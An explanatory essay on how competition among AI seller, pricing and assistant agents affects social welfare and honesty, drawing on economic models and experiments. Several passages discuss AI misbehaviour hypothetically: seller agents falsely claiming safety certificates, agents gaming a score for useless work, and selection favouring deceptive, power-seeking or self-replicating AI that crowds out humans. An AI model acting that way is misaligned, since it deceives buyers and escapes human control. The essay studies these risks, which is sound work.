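# Competition among AI agents and its effects on social welfare

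## What AI agents compete for and how social welfare is counted

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as writing a product listing or setting a price, on behalf of a person or firm, called its principal. Firms now use these agents to compete for business, and they profit when their agent's listing outsells a rival's or when people open their chatbot more often than a competitor's. Economists and AI researchers disagree about whether this competition raises or lowers social welfare, meaning the total benefits minus the total losses for everyone it affects, including people who took no part. They also disagree about how it affects moral constraints, which are limits, such as not lying, that an agent keeps to even when breaking them would be profitable. Competition may weaken these constraints if honest agents lose sales to dishonest ones, or protect them if buyers notice the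 dishonesty and leave.

### Four kinds of competitor

Seller agents price, describe or sell something for their principal. Amazon's Seller Assistant, for example, forecasts sales and recommends actions for independent merchants in Amazon's store. By Amazon's own count, the assistant had more than 230,000 monthly users in 2025, and they accepted its recommendations over 90 percent of the time, though a high acceptance rate is weak evidence that the advice was good. Amazon also reports that merchants made more than 12 million listings that year with its generative tools. Marketplace Pulse's 2026 survey, *How Marketplace Sellers Are Using AI*, covers online merchants with combined yearly revenue of over $2 billion. Of these merchants, 83.4 percent use AI in their business and 63.5 percent use it to improve listings, while far fewer use it for pricing. Much of this use is still people writing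 copy with a tool. When asked where AI had helped, 25.4 percent said it had not yet produced a measurable result anywhere, more than named any specific benefit.

Pricing agents are seller agents that only set prices. *This time it's personal* (Lombardelli and Patel, 2026), an article for the Bank of England, reports that some British theme parks have replaced fixed weekday and weekend rates with an algorithm that sets the ticket price from the number of tickets sold so far. The Bank's survey of businesses, run over the three months to January 2026, found that 21 percent of consumer-facing firms used algorithms to adjust prices to demand, capacity or rivals' prices, and that 31 percent expected to within a year. The American evidence is less direct because it comes from job adverts. The San Francisco Fed's *AI-Powered Algorithmic Pricing and Monetary Policy* (2026) finds that the share of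 advertised pricing jobs asking for AI skills rose from 0.12 percent in 2010 to 3 percent in 2025. A firm that buys its pricing software from a vendor may never post such an advert, so the share of firms using AI to set prices could be much higher. Systems that plan and act with little supervision are rarer than simple algorithms. A November 2025 survey in McKinsey's *The AI advantage in B2B pricing* found that their use in business-to-business pricing was generally under 10 percent.

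Some firms use AI to produce content for attention, which they measure as engagement (clicks, time spent or return visits). The marketing agency Graphite describes companies publishing AI-written articles to draw visitors from Google Search and social media. By its count, reported in Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), the share of online articles that are mainly AI-generated has stayed near 50 percent for more than a year. For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran a detection program over 10,000 English-language webpages from July 2026 and found signs of AI authorship on 10 percent. The two figures are compatible because the second covers every sort of page, including pages older than ChatGPT. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, the share was 35 percent, though Pew Research Center, which published the study,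 cautions that only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a date. Commercial (.com) addresses showed signs of AI authorship about ten times as often as .edu or .gov ones, as one would expect if the motive were mostly traffic. Much of the effort seems to fail, since Graphite found that AI-generated articles largely do not appear in Google or ChatGPT.

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude compete for users. OpenAI claims that ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. In October 2026 ChatGPT had 55.7 percent of visits to generative-AI websites, Gemini 24.2 percent and Claude 11.5 percent, up from 2.3 percent a year before, according to traffic data in 林 (2026), *Gemini破10億 流量仍不及對手一半*. These figures exclude phone apps, where Gemini gets much of its use. An assistant is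 unusual in that it acts for its user while its developer profits from its popularity.

An assistant becomes a buyer agent when it searches for, compares and chooses goods for its user. So far, people use assistants more for searching than for choosing. Salesforce figures in KTVU's *Black Friday online orders up 5% as AI, social shopping surge* show that one shopper in five starts in an AI tool, but only about 8 percent have let an agent make a purchase. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that visits to American retail sites from AI services rose 91 percent on Cyber Monday, but etailment's *KI-Shopping* (2026) notes that Adobe did not give these visits as a share of all traffic. Data companies disagree about whether these visitors are more likely to buy than others. Adobe found that they were 72 percent more likely to, while Quantum Metric found that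 3.01 percent of AI-referred visits ended in a purchase, compared with 3.82 percent of all visits. For now, therefore, humans usually still read the copy that seller agents write.

### Welfare in a small market

Suppose a buyer would pay at most 10 for a good that costs the seller 4 to make. Her consumer surplus is the most she would pay minus the price, and his producer surplus is the price minus his cost. At a price of 5, she gains 5 and he gains 1. At a price of 9, she gains 1 and he gains 5. Total surplus is 6 either way, because the price only moves money between them.

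Now suppose the good is worth only 2 to her and still costs 4 to make. If she knows this, she doesn't buy it, which is the right outcome. If a seller agent falsely persuades her that it is worth 10 and she pays 5, the seller gains 1 and she loses 3. Together they are 2 worse off than without the sale, because labour and materials worth 4 went into something worth 2. Raising the price to 9 increases her loss to 7 and the seller's gain to 5, so the total loss is still 2.

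Some lies do not change total welfare. If a good costs the seller 4 and is worth 7 to the buyer, but a false claim gets the buyer to pay 9, the sale still creates 3, and the lie only moves money from the buyer to the seller. Welfare accounting includes the consequences of a lie but does not count the lie itself as a harm, so someone who thinks deception is wrong in itself will find the accounting incomplete.

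An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no say in the transaction. If the sale of the good worth 10 also leaves a third party 7 worse off, the total is minus 1, although buyer and seller are both pleased with the deal. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon AI Tool Offers Merchants' Products Without Their Consent* (2026) describes a case with both a benefit and a cost. Sarah Burzio, who runs a stationery business and does not sell on Amazon, discovered that an experimental Amazon tool had copied her listings and was placing orders with her for Amazon's customers. She welcomed the sales at first, but then began receiving complaints about listings she had not written.

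Business stealing occurs when one competitor's gain comes only from another's loss. For example, two sellers offer the same good at a price of 7. The good costs either seller 4 to supply and is worth 10 to the buyer, who is about to choose the first seller. The second seller spends 1 on a livelier listing and takes the sale. He earns 2, the first seller loses the 3 he would have earned, and the buyer still gains 3, so the total gain falls from 6 to 5. If the first seller also spends 1 on his listing, the total falls to 4. The second seller's spending would be worthwhile if the new listing gave the buyer true information that led her to a good worth 12 to her at the same cost of 4, because the total would then be 7.

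| Case | Buyer | Sellers | Third party | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good worth 10, price 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Good worth 10, price 9 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Good worth 2, sold at 5 by a false claim | −3 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Good worth 10, price 5, harm of 7 to an outsider | 5 | 1 | −7 | −1 |
| Good worth 10, price 7, rival spends 1 to take the sale | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |

With more than one buyer, a high price can also reduce the total value. If a second buyer values the good at 7, both buy at a price of 5 and the total is 9. At a price of 9, only the first buys and the total is 6. Economists call the lost 3 a deadweight loss. A seller who could charge the first buyer 9 and the second 6 would restore the total to 9 and keep 7 of it. Lombardelli and Patel see firms moving towards such personalised prices, and note that this may bring in customers who previously could not afford the good.

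### Why economists expect competition to help

If one seller charges 9, a rival with the same costs can charge 8 and still make a profit, and the undercutting can continue until the price is close to the cost of 4. A seller who finds a way to make the good for 3 can outlast the others, and one whose product is worth 12 to buyers will draw them away from a product worth 10. All of this can happen without anyone caring about welfare. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) takes the formal version of this argument, a pair of results called the welfare theorems, as its benchmark for markets with AI agents. Under the first theorem's conditions, a competitive market reaches an outcome in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing, though the shares may not be fair.

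AI agents could bring real markets closer to this ideal. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue that buyer agents can compare every offer because searching takes them so little effort, and that advertising that carries no information should rarely sway them. Demand would then shift to better products, and firms would have reason to invest in what people want instead of what they can be talked into. The paper treats the net effect on welfare as an open empirical question. The case for competition also holds only under certain conditions.

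Buyers need to know what they are buying, but they may not know when seller agents write the descriptions they rely on. Having a buyer agent read the descriptions may not be enough, because firms have already begun tailoring content to influence language models, and Shahidi and colleagues expect firms to make prices harder to compare as well.

Sellers must also lack market power, the ability to hold a price well above cost without losing the customer. Sellers that use pricing agents may not meet this condition, because in some experiments such agents have learned to keep prices high together. Adams, Liu and Miller (2026), in *Who Uses AI for Pricing?*, found that larger and more productive American firms are more likely to adopt AI pricing, and that adopters then grow faster and become more profitable. The higher profit could come from better management of stock and capacity or from greater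 market power. In British hotels, the share of room rates that change at least monthly rose from about 15 percent in 2005 to roughly 80 percent, yet hotel prices rose broadly in line with those of other services. This offers some reassurance, but we cannot tell from it what hotels would have charged without the algorithms.

Another condition is the absence of externalities, which is doubtful for content made to attract attention. An extra article costs its publisher very little, but it gives every reader and search engine more to sort through. Shahidi and colleagues describe the same problem in hiring. When AI makes a tailored cover letter almost free, each applicant has good reason to send more, which raises employers' screening costs and makes the best candidate harder to find.

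Finally, prices have to reflect what people value. Many people use assistants for free, so developers have no price to show what an answer was worth to them, and see engagement instead. A different problem arises when assistants buy things for their users, because an agent never knows its user's wishes completely and will make some mistakes. Hadfield and Koh explain that these mistakes do not affect market prices if each consumer is too small to move the price and if the errors are independent and average out to zero. A bias towards one marketplace, or manipulation by an outsider, would violate the second condition. Three assistants received over 90 percent of the web traffic in the October figures, so a bias in any one of them could affect many purchases in the same direction. Buyers could still benefit, since Hadfield and Koh cite a model in which agents' imperfect choices lower market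 prices enough to leave consumers better off despite the mistakes.

### Prices, truth and wasted effort

Arguments about competing agents often conflate whether prices are right, whether quality and truth suffer, and whether effort is wasted. The answers can differ within a single market. Two hotels' pricing agents might keep room rates inflated while describing every room accurately. Sellers of phone chargers might keep undercutting each other's prices while lying about safety. A third market could have low prices and honest listings while every seller spends most of its margin trying to write better marketing copy than the others. Stronger competition would help the hotel guests, but it might not help the charger buyers and would probably increase the spending on copy.

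Evidence on waste is the hardest to interpret. A quarter of sellers in the Marketplace Pulse survey saw no measurable result, which would be expected either if the tools were useless or if sellers were in an arms race, where everyone's listings improve together and nobody pulls ahead.

Competition can waste effort, and it can also prevent a deal. Hadfield and Koh point out that a principal in a negotiation often does better with a representative who is less eager to agree, and that an AI agent's preferences are, in theory, easier to choose than a human's. In the small market, the buyer and seller have a surplus of 6 to share. If each instructs their agent to accept no less than 4 of it, no price satisfies both, and the whole 6 is lost. Hadfield and Koh call this a "race to the bottom".

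Some hold that competition among AI agents erodes moral constraints, because an agent that keeps a costly constraint loses business to one that drops it. Others expect competition to keep agents in line with users' interests, because users can leave an agent that serves them badly. A third view is that agents will tend to serve whoever funds them, whether users or advertisers. Some economists think the danger is too little competition, because pricing agents can learn to keep prices high without any agreement between their principals.

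## The view that competition erodes moral constraints

Suppose two firms that sell phone chargers use seller agents to write their listings. One agent claims a safety certificate that the charger lacks, and the other keeps to the truth. If the false claim wins sales and nobody ever makes the firm pay for it, the lying agent will probably take a growing share of the market. Neither firm needs to be unusually greedy, and the honest agent need not change its conduct at all, because losing customers is enough. The argument rests on four premises:

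1. Breaking the constraint pays.
2. Agents that earn more grow, or other principals copy them.
3. The people they deceive cannot detect the breach or cannot punish it.
4. No outside authority punishes it either.

The argument applies only to constraints that put the agents who keep them at a competitive disadvantage. Breaking a constraint can lose money, as when a false claim leads to refunds and bad reviews that cost more than the extra sales earn. When honesty does not reduce profits, honest agents have no disadvantage and competition does not drive them out.

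Higher earnings do not always lead to growth either. A full hotel cannot accept more guests, however persuasive its listing. Its rivals might copy the listing, but they first have to work out which part attracted guests. If dishonest sellers do not grow and their rivals do not copy them, they earn more, but honest sellers survive. AI agents probably make growth and copying easier, since a firm can run a thousand copies of an agent that sells well.

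If buyers can detect and punish a breach of a moral constraint, the breach becomes unprofitable in the long run, and competition starts to protect honesty. Buyers who discover a deception can leave and warn others. This works for coffee, which people buy often and judge by drinking it, but works badly for a charger that overheats once in ten thousand uses. Third parties can rarely punish anyone through the market because they have no purchase to withhold.

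The outside authority could be a court, a regulator or a marketplace that removes sellers. It does not need to catch every offender, as long as the expected punishment is larger than the gain.

### How fast dishonest agents would spread

Suppose an honest agent earns 1.00 a round, an unscrupulous agent earns 1.10, and each type multiplies in proportion to its earnings. If 1 percent of agents are unscrupulous at the start, the ratio of unscrupulous to honest agents is 1/99. Each round multiplies that ratio by 1.10, so after n rounds it is 1.10ⁿ/99. The ratio passes 1 when n is greater than ln 99/ln 1.10, or about 48.2, so unscrupulous agents are in the majority after 49 rounds. An observer might miss the early growth, because unscrupulous agents are only 6.4 percent of the population after 20 rounds. Their share reaches 99 percent after 97 rounds.

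With an advantage of 0.01 instead of 0.10, the takeover takes 462 rounds. If each round lasts a week, that is nearly nine years instead of less than one, which would give a regulator much more time to act.

An expected penalty above 0.10 a round reverses the result. If an authority catches one in twenty unscrupulous agents each round and fines their principals 3.00, the expected penalty is 0.15 and unscrupulous agents' average earnings fall to 0.95. Their share of the population would then fall from half to 1 percent in 90 rounds. A fine of 3.00 may be hard to collect from a principal who earns 1.10 a round. Expulsion also works if offenders lose both the round's earnings and their place in the market, and the authority catches more than one in eleven each round.

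The calculation assumes that the advantage stays the same as dishonesty spreads. A false certificate sells chargers because buyers believe certificates, and they may stop believing them once most are false. If the advantage disappears when 40 percent of agents lie, the share of agents who lie settles at 40 percent. Honest sellers survive but have trouble convincing buyers that they are honest.

### Shleifer and Alexander on people and firms

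In *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, Shleifer (2004) argues that honest sellers may also change their behaviour. He assumes that a firm's owner values ethical conduct but spends more on it when he is richer. Suppose the owner makes a good for 4 and sells it for 7. A rival then cuts costs by employing children and brings the market price down to 5, which reduces the owner's margin from 3 to 1. His values have not changed, but he can now afford less ethical conduct and may start to hire children too.

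Shleifer's five examples are child labour, bribes that reduce a firm's taxes or tariffs, very high executive pay, manipulated company earnings and commercial ventures by universities. Such bribes spread under competition because they cut the firm's costs, whereas a bribe for a permit the firm was already entitled to raises its costs and gives it a reason to report the bribe. During the technology bubble, a firm that inflated its earnings could raise money more cheaply than one that reported them accurately. Shleifer does not claim that all of this conduct lowers welfare. He thinks a ban on child labour could leave families worse off where the alternative is hunger.

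Shleifer doubts the usual remedies. Consumers may eventually turn against child labour, but for now most want cheaper shoes, and a subcontractor that waits for opinion to change goes out of business. Moral pressure works on Nike because its brand gives it profits to spare, but it works much less well on firms that barely break even. Regulation often fails where enforcement is weak. Shleifer is still optimistic about the long run because competition also makes societies richer. Richer people pay more for ethical conduct, both privately and through government, and he expects their ethics to become less tribal. His optimism depends on economic growth and on people spending their new income this way. For AI agents, the effect would also have to come through their principals and buyers, since the agents have no income of their own to spend on ethical conduct.

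Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) describes competitions in which people drop a constraint to get ahead and everyone, including them, ends up worse off. In one example, a thousand fish farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month if the water were clean. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so together they earn nothing. If all of them run a filter that costs $300 a month, each earns $700. An owner who then switches his filter off earns $999 while the others earn $699, and they have the same reason to switch theirs off. Alexander names the process after Moloch, the idol in Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*. He says it is held back by several things, including spare resources, physical limits and people's ability to coordinate, and he expects technology to remove some of them. He argues by example and gives no data on how often such traps occur. The lake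 example also leaves out competitors who gain overall when a constraint is dropped. All the farm owners would vote for a law requiring filters, but a seller who profits from lying might vote against a law requiring honest listings.

### AI agents under natural selection

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies the argument to AI systems themselves. He uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection in any population: individuals differ, they pass on their characteristics, and some variants spread faster than others. AI agents could differ in their goals and planning ability. They could pass on characteristics when developers customise earlier versions, or when agents design new agents or imitate each other. Hendrycks expects competition between companies and between militaries to favour agents that deceive people and gain power.

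Lewontin's conditions imply that some traits will spread, but not which ones. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, supports the claim that selection often favours selfishness with the examples of lions that kill cubs and viruses that evade immune defences. No breeder chose those traits, but in *The Selfish Machine*, a reply to Hendrycks, Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich argue that humans with foresight choose which AI systems to keep, and may choose docile and obedient ones even in a ruthless market. They accept that AI systems reproducing without human supervision could be gravely dangerous. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) reports that a recent paper in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* argues that an era of "evolvable AI" is beginning, so this exception may become more relevant.

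The reply is strong against the fear that agents will turn on their principals, but weaker against the fear that they will deceive others in markets. A breeder can produce a guard dog that obeys its owner and bites strangers. Likewise, a firm can choose a seller agent that follows the firm's every instruction and misleads customers. Human selection protects buyers only if the people who select the agents have a reason to care about buyers.

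Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether market prices could protect people. In their model, software decides how much of a machine's output becomes new machines, which run the same software, and how much becomes goods for people. In the efficient economy, each machine builds one replacement and people consume the rest. If a small coding error makes some machines build slightly more than one, those machines multiply faster and people get less.

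If buyers could read the software perfectly, they would pay less for the self-promoting machines, firms would use fewer of them, and the machines would die out. Ely and Szentes then suppose that buyers see only a noisy signal of each machine's performance. A machine that deviates only slightly is hard to distinguish from a good one, and as the deviation gets smaller, the price penalty shrinks faster than the reproductive advantage. For illustration, suppose a deviation of size d brings an advantage of d and a penalty of 10d². A deviation of 0.2 fails because its penalty is 0.4, but a deviation of 0.01 spreads because its penalty is only 0.001. Unless the signal is perfect, the only stable outcome in the model is that machines make only machines and human consumption falls to zero.

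For seller agents, this suggests that mild exaggeration is harder to stop than outright fraud. The disastrous endpoint is much less likely for them, because it requires software that builds its own successors and a market with no defence except prices. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) finds a larger role for prices by assuming that the agents' aims stay fixed. These agents value both their firm's profit and a score for useless work, such as passing a test without solving the problem. When many agents neglect their real work, firms need fewer employees and wages fall. Each remaining unit of useful work then becomes more profitable, which draws the agents back to it. This restraint weakens if neglect also makes an economy-wide loss more likely, because such a loss reduces profits but not the score.

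### Chassang's farming game

In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) asks whether AI agents could discipline each other if nobody else did. He gives each of 100 simulated farms an AI manager with a "constitution", a short list of principles in plain English. Half of the farms grow barley and half grow hops. The managers, which all run on OpenAI's gpt-6-luna model, play 100 rounds. In each round, a manager chooses a seed, meets a manager who grows the other crop, reads that manager's constitution and decides whether to trade. If both agree, they make beer. Each then decides how much of its beer to send to humans and how much to invest in expansion.

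At the end of the round, 40 farms die, and new farms go to the surviving lines in proportion to the beer they invested. If two farms each have 4 units of beer, and one invests all of it while the other sends half to humans, the first can expect twice as many new farms. Each new farm inherits its parent's constitution. Managers also revise their constitutions every round based on recent results, with a 25 percent chance for each manager that the model rewrites one principle from scratch.

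An agent that simply shares is therefore at a disadvantage. Chassang tests whether refusing to trade with selfish agents can make up for it. In his mathematical version of the game, the rule "share, and trade only with those who share" fails. Agents can lose out by refusing trades, and nobody punishes them if they stop refusing. Agents that share but trade with everyone can therefore enter, and once they are common, selfish agents can enter too. Adding a rule against trading with these lenient agents leaves the same problem, because nobody punishes agents for ignoring the new rule. The remedy is a self-referential rule to trade only with agents whose constitutions include that same rule.

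Such "norm enforcers" can defeat a small group of selfish agents. Let u be the selfish share of the population and s the fraction of beer that enforcers send to humans. Each type ends up trading only with its own kind, so an enforcer invests (1 − s)(1 − u) on average and a selfish agent invests u. If enforcers send half, a selfish minority of 20 percent shrinks because enforcers invest more than selfish agents (0.4 versus 0.2), but a minority of 40 percent grows because enforcers invest less (0.3 versus 0.4). The tipping point is a selfish share of one third. Once selfish agents have taken over, enforcers would have to grow from nothing to two thirds of the population to win it back, so recurring random changes favor selfish agents. In a population of ten with very rare mutations, enforcers would make up only about 0.2 percent in the long run.

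Chassang's answer is a "pragmatic" norm enforcer, which shares and refuses trades only while agents like it are a large majority. In the theory, this agent behaves selfishly when it is outnumbered, so it survives to share later. The gentler simulated version returned 50 percent of its beer if its trading partner had promised to share and 30 percent otherwise, and it relaxed its trading rules whenever farms had sent less than 40 percent of all beer to humans in the previous round.

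| Starting constitution | Beer sent to humans | Share of all beer | Total beer made | Trades completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares, trades with anyone | 2,371 | 13.9% | 17,016 | 99.1% |
| Shares, refuses non-sharers | 3,412 | 21.6% | 15,787 | 91.8% |
| Norm enforcer | 3,472 | 26.7% | 13,034 | 76.3% |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | 4,334 | 33.0% | 13,162 | 76.5% |

These are averages over ten runs for each constitution. Norm enforcers sent humans a larger share than agents with the simpler refusal rule, but almost the same amount of beer, because they rejected so many productive trades. Pragmatic enforcers sent about 25 percent more than norm enforcers, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. The share going to humans still fell under all four constitutions. By rounds 80 to 100, it was down to about 6 percent under the first three. Under the pragmatic constitution, it stayed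 above the levels for the two other enforcing constitutions throughout. The four constitutions ranked in the same order in ten runs with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B.

Competition may not have caused all of the decline. A constitution holds at most ten principles, and the revision step pushes managers to record which seeds yield most, so these notes could crowd out a promise to humans even without selection. Because the treatments differ only in their starting constitution, they cannot separate crowding from selection. Assigning new farms at random would help distinguish the two. Chassang also set high death and mutation rates to limit the cost of the simulations, so the rounds have no obvious equivalent in calendar time.

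The game differs most from real markets in that its managers can read each other's principles before trading. Chassang concedes that outsiders may be unable to verify a firm's agents without access to its internal information. The game also excludes human control by design, so it assumes the fourth premise and cannot test it.

### Experiments on people

Several experiments have tested whether competition makes people behave less morally. In *Morals and Markets* (2013), Falk and Szech had participants choose between receiving 10 euros and saving a laboratory mouse from being killed. About 46 percent of those deciding alone took the money. In a market where one buyer and one seller bargained over 20 euros, about 72 percent of sellers accepted 10 euros or less to let the mouse be killed. In a market with several buyers and sellers, about 76 percent did.

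Critics questioned whether the market caused the difference. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir reproduced the main result in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (2023), but their additional treatments cast doubt on the market as the cause. A seller in a market may also think that somebody else will trade if he refuses. However, Dewatripont and Tirole argue in *The Morality of Markets* (2022) that intense competition does not crowd out ethics based on consequences.

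For *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), Huber, Dreber and colleagues invited research teams to design an online test of whether competition affects moral behaviour, then randomly assigned 18,123 people to 45 of the designs. In one design, participants reported how many puzzles they had solved and received £0.10 for each. Those in the competitive version also received £0.70 if they reported more than a randomly chosen rival, which gave them an extra reason to lie. In another design, people competed for a £10 prize in a task with sliders and then decided how much of £0.50 to give to charity.

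Across all designs, competition made behaviour slightly worse, with an average effect of −0.086 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval −0.144 to −0.027). If behaviour follows a bell curve, a random person from the competitive group would behave worse than a random person from the control group about 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if competition had no effect. Effects varied widely between designs. Four showed clear harm and one showed a clear benefit, and Huber and colleagues estimate that a single new design could plausibly produce an effect anywhere from −0.48 to +0.31 standard deviations. In the half of the designs that other teams had rated higher for quality, the average effect was not distinguishable from zero.

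The four premises suggest that competition does the most harm where bad behaviour helps a person win. Bad behaviour helped in 26 of the 45 designs, including the puzzle task, but not in the other 19. Huber and colleagues found no clear difference between the two sets of designs, though they warn that the comparison has little statistical power. Their participants were also competing for small sums against strangers online, with no business at stake.

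### How far the human results apply to AI agents

These experiments compare how the same kinds of people act with and without competition, but they do not let the winners multiply or drive the losers out of business. The selection argument could therefore be right even if competition changed no one's character, because a population can become less honest when its less honest members displace the others. For the same reason, a small average effect in people is weak evidence that markets for AI agents will remain honest.

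The results are more relevant to Shleifer's mechanism, in which competition changes what a given decision-maker is willing to do. That decision-maker is often still the person who writes the agent's instructions. The agent's own response is harder to predict from human data, because a person who lies for £0.70 may feel guilty, whereas an AI agent's honesty depends on its training and instructions. Further training on sales can alter that honesty directly, a possibility that El and Zou test in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025).

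Copying can also spread either dishonesty or honesty. A deceptive sales prompt could reach thousands of agents in a day, much faster than a dishonest habit could spread among shopkeepers. But a developer whose model runs many competing seller agents could make them all more honest with one update, which no one can do with shopkeepers. Whether the developer would do so depends on what it gains or loses, so competition between developers matters as well as competition between sellers.

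## The view that competition keeps agents in line with users' interests

If misled buyers and badly advised users can switch to a competitor, firms have a reason to choose honest agents even if nobody forces them to. Some economists and computer scientists go further and argue that competition need not worsen conduct even where dishonesty is profitable, or that rivals with different biases can correct each other.

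### Repeat custom

Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler set out the argument that repeat business can keep sellers honest in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981). Suppose a good costs 4 to make and sells for 9, so an honest seller earns 5 each month from a regular customer. He can cheat in any month, for instance by sending something worse than he described. Cheating earns him an extra 20, but the customer never comes back.

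Let δ be what a profit of 1 next month is worth to the seller today. It is below 1 because he may be impatient or go out of business, or the customer may move away. Honesty is worth 5 + 5δ + 5δ² + … = 5/(1 − δ), while cheating is worth 25 once. Honesty therefore pays only if 5/(1 − δ) ≥ 25, or δ ≥ 0.8. In general, with a margin of m and an extra gain of g from cheating, the condition is δ ≥ g/(g + m).

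Price competition, which economists usually welcome, weakens this incentive to be honest because it shrinks the margin m. If rivals push the margin down from 5 to 1, δ has to be at least 20/21, or about 0.95. If the margin falls to zero, no amount of patience is enough to keep the seller honest, because it loses nothing when the customer leaves.

Klein and Leffler answer that sensible buyers will distrust a price that is too low. If δ is 0.9, the smallest margin that keeps the seller honest is about 2.22, so anyone who charges less than 6.22 is probably planning to cheat. Undercutting then stops at 6.22, and sellers compete in other ways, such as building a brand that would become worthless if they cheated. This works only if buyers know roughly what the seller's costs are and what he could gain by cheating. A buyer agent told to find the lowest price would pick the sellers most likely to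 cheat.

A seller who can cheaply change identity also escapes the punishment. If reopening under another name costs 2, and buyers treat new shops like old ones, he cheats to gain 20, pays the 2 and keeps selling. Buyers could refuse to trust any shop without a long record, but that would also hurt honest newcomers. AI agents probably make this worse, since a principal can relaunch the same seller agent under a new shop name within minutes.

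OpenAI, by contrast, cannot drop the ChatGPT name without losing most of what makes the product valuable. The threat of losing repeat business should therefore discipline the large assistants more than anonymous marketplace sellers, provided users notice when an assistant has served them badly. In the example with δ at 0.9, losing the customer costs the seller 45 in future profit, so the risk outweighs a gain of 20 only if the customer has at least a 44 percent chance of noticing.

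### Owners with a conscience

Repeat business cannot protect anyone when customers reward bad conduct. Misleading advertising raises sales, and a doctor who prescribes opioids freely attracts patients who want them. In such markets, suppliers often excuse their conduct by saying that someone else would do the same if they refused. Dewatripont and Tirole accept that many suppliers think this way, but deny that stronger competition makes them behave worse.

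Suppose a firm could charge 2 more for each phone charger by falsely claiming a safety certificate, and its owner dislikes deceiving a customer as much as losing 3. If he describes the charger truthfully and charges 2 less, he keeps the same customers. He loses 2 on each sale but avoids guilt that he minds as much as losing 3, so he tells the truth. This comparison doesn't depend on how many rivals he has or how quickly customers switch. An owner who dislikes deceiving a customer only as much as losing 1 will therefore lie, regardless of the number of rivals.

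Dewatripont and Tirole prove this "irrelevance result" for any degree of ethical conduct, which they call a. The supplier chooses the level at which

αW′(a) = c′(a) + φ′(a).

The left side of the equation is the social benefit of slightly better conduct on one unit of output, W′(a), multiplied by α, the weight that the supplier gives to ethics. The right side is the extra production cost, c′(a), plus the price cut that keeps customers from leaving, φ′(a). Demand for the supplier's product does not appear in the equation because two effects of competition cancel out. When customers have many alternatives, they leave a scrupulous supplier more readily, but the supplier's margin is already thin, so it loses less money on each customer who leaves.

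Dewatripont and Tirole's conclusion conflicts with Shleifer's because they assume the owner trades money for ethics at a fixed rate, whereas Shleifer assumes he spends more on ethics as he gets richer. Which is right depends on how real owners respond to lower profits, and theory alone cannot settle that. Dewatripont and Tirole cite a 2015 experiment by Bartling and colleagues in which sellers set a price and chose between a clean product and a cheaper polluting one. Stronger competition did not reduce the concern participants showed for people outside the market.

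The result also assumes that lying to a thousand customers troubles the owner a thousand times as much as lying to one. Someone who follows a rule such as "never lie" may not think this way. Suppose an owner would give up to 1,000 a month to keep the rule, however many customers he has. If lying earns him 2 more per sale, he keeps the rule at 300 sales a month and breaks it at 800. He therefore becomes less honest when competition eliminates his rivals and leaves him with more customers, and more honest when new entrants take customers away. Most people would describe honesty as this kind of rule. A seller agent can serve a great many customers at little extra cost, so a principal who uses one may find the rule expensive to keep.

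Prices must also be free to move. A taxi driver with regulated fares cannot offer a discount to make up for conduct his passengers dislike. He can compete only through his conduct, so stronger competition raises standards if customers reward good conduct and lowers them if customers reward bad conduct. Free assistants look similar. If an assistant tells users unwelcome truths, its developer cannot keep them by cutting a price that is already zero, although it could offer them more generous usage limits.

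The most ethical suppliers are a further exception, because they may run out of money. If competition pushes the price of a falsely certified charger down to 5, the honest owner has to charge 3 to keep his customers, and each charger costs him 4 to make. He would accept that loss, but his firm could not survive it. In Dewatripont and Tirole's analysis, not-for-profits and unusually scrupulous firms set prices at cost and behave as well as they can afford to. Where customers reward bad conduct, all suppliers' standards converge on those of the least ethical profit-seeking firm as competition intensifies. A single such firm entering a market of not-for-profits is enough to cause this.

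Dewatripont and Tirole find some support in a 2005 study of American hospitals by Arnould and colleagues. Not-for-profit hospitals that faced more competition from for-profit ones tied managers' pay and job security more closely to financial results. Dewatripont and Tirole prefer sheltering ethical suppliers from such rivals, or changing how firms are governed, to weakening competition everywhere.

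In *The Morality of Markets. A Critique*, Ponthière and Stevens (2024) think that this exception matters more than the rule. They model a market with two firms, one with a conscience and one without, where customers will pay for good conduct. The selfish firm always chooses an ethical level of 1, because that is what customers will pay for. Under mild competition, the ethical firm chooses 1.75. As competition gets stronger, it can no longer afford this and drops to 1.57, then 1.34, then 1.11. Customers' preferences keep the level from falling below 1, but the owner's conscience ends up having almost no effect. Ponthière and Stevens add that the irrelevance result cannot show that markets lead to good conduct, since conduct that competition leaves unchanged may have been bad to begin with.

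Another objection is that competition can weaken firms' incentive to behave ethically when buyers can't observe each firm's conduct. Baland and Ferroni (2026), in *Do market forces erode moral actions?*, assume that buyers know only how ethical an industry is on average. When Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests, for example, people became suspicious of other carmakers too. If buyers would pay 2 more for an industry that was one unit more ethical, a monopolist who improves by one unit can charge the full 2. One of ten equal firms raises the average by only a tenth of a unit, so it can charge just 0.2 more while bearing the whole cost of its improvement. In one version of their model, where firms give ethics an illustrative weight of 1 and buyers give it a weight of 2, a monopolist chooses an ethical level of 2.30, each of two firms chooses 1.41, and each of ten chooses 0.77.

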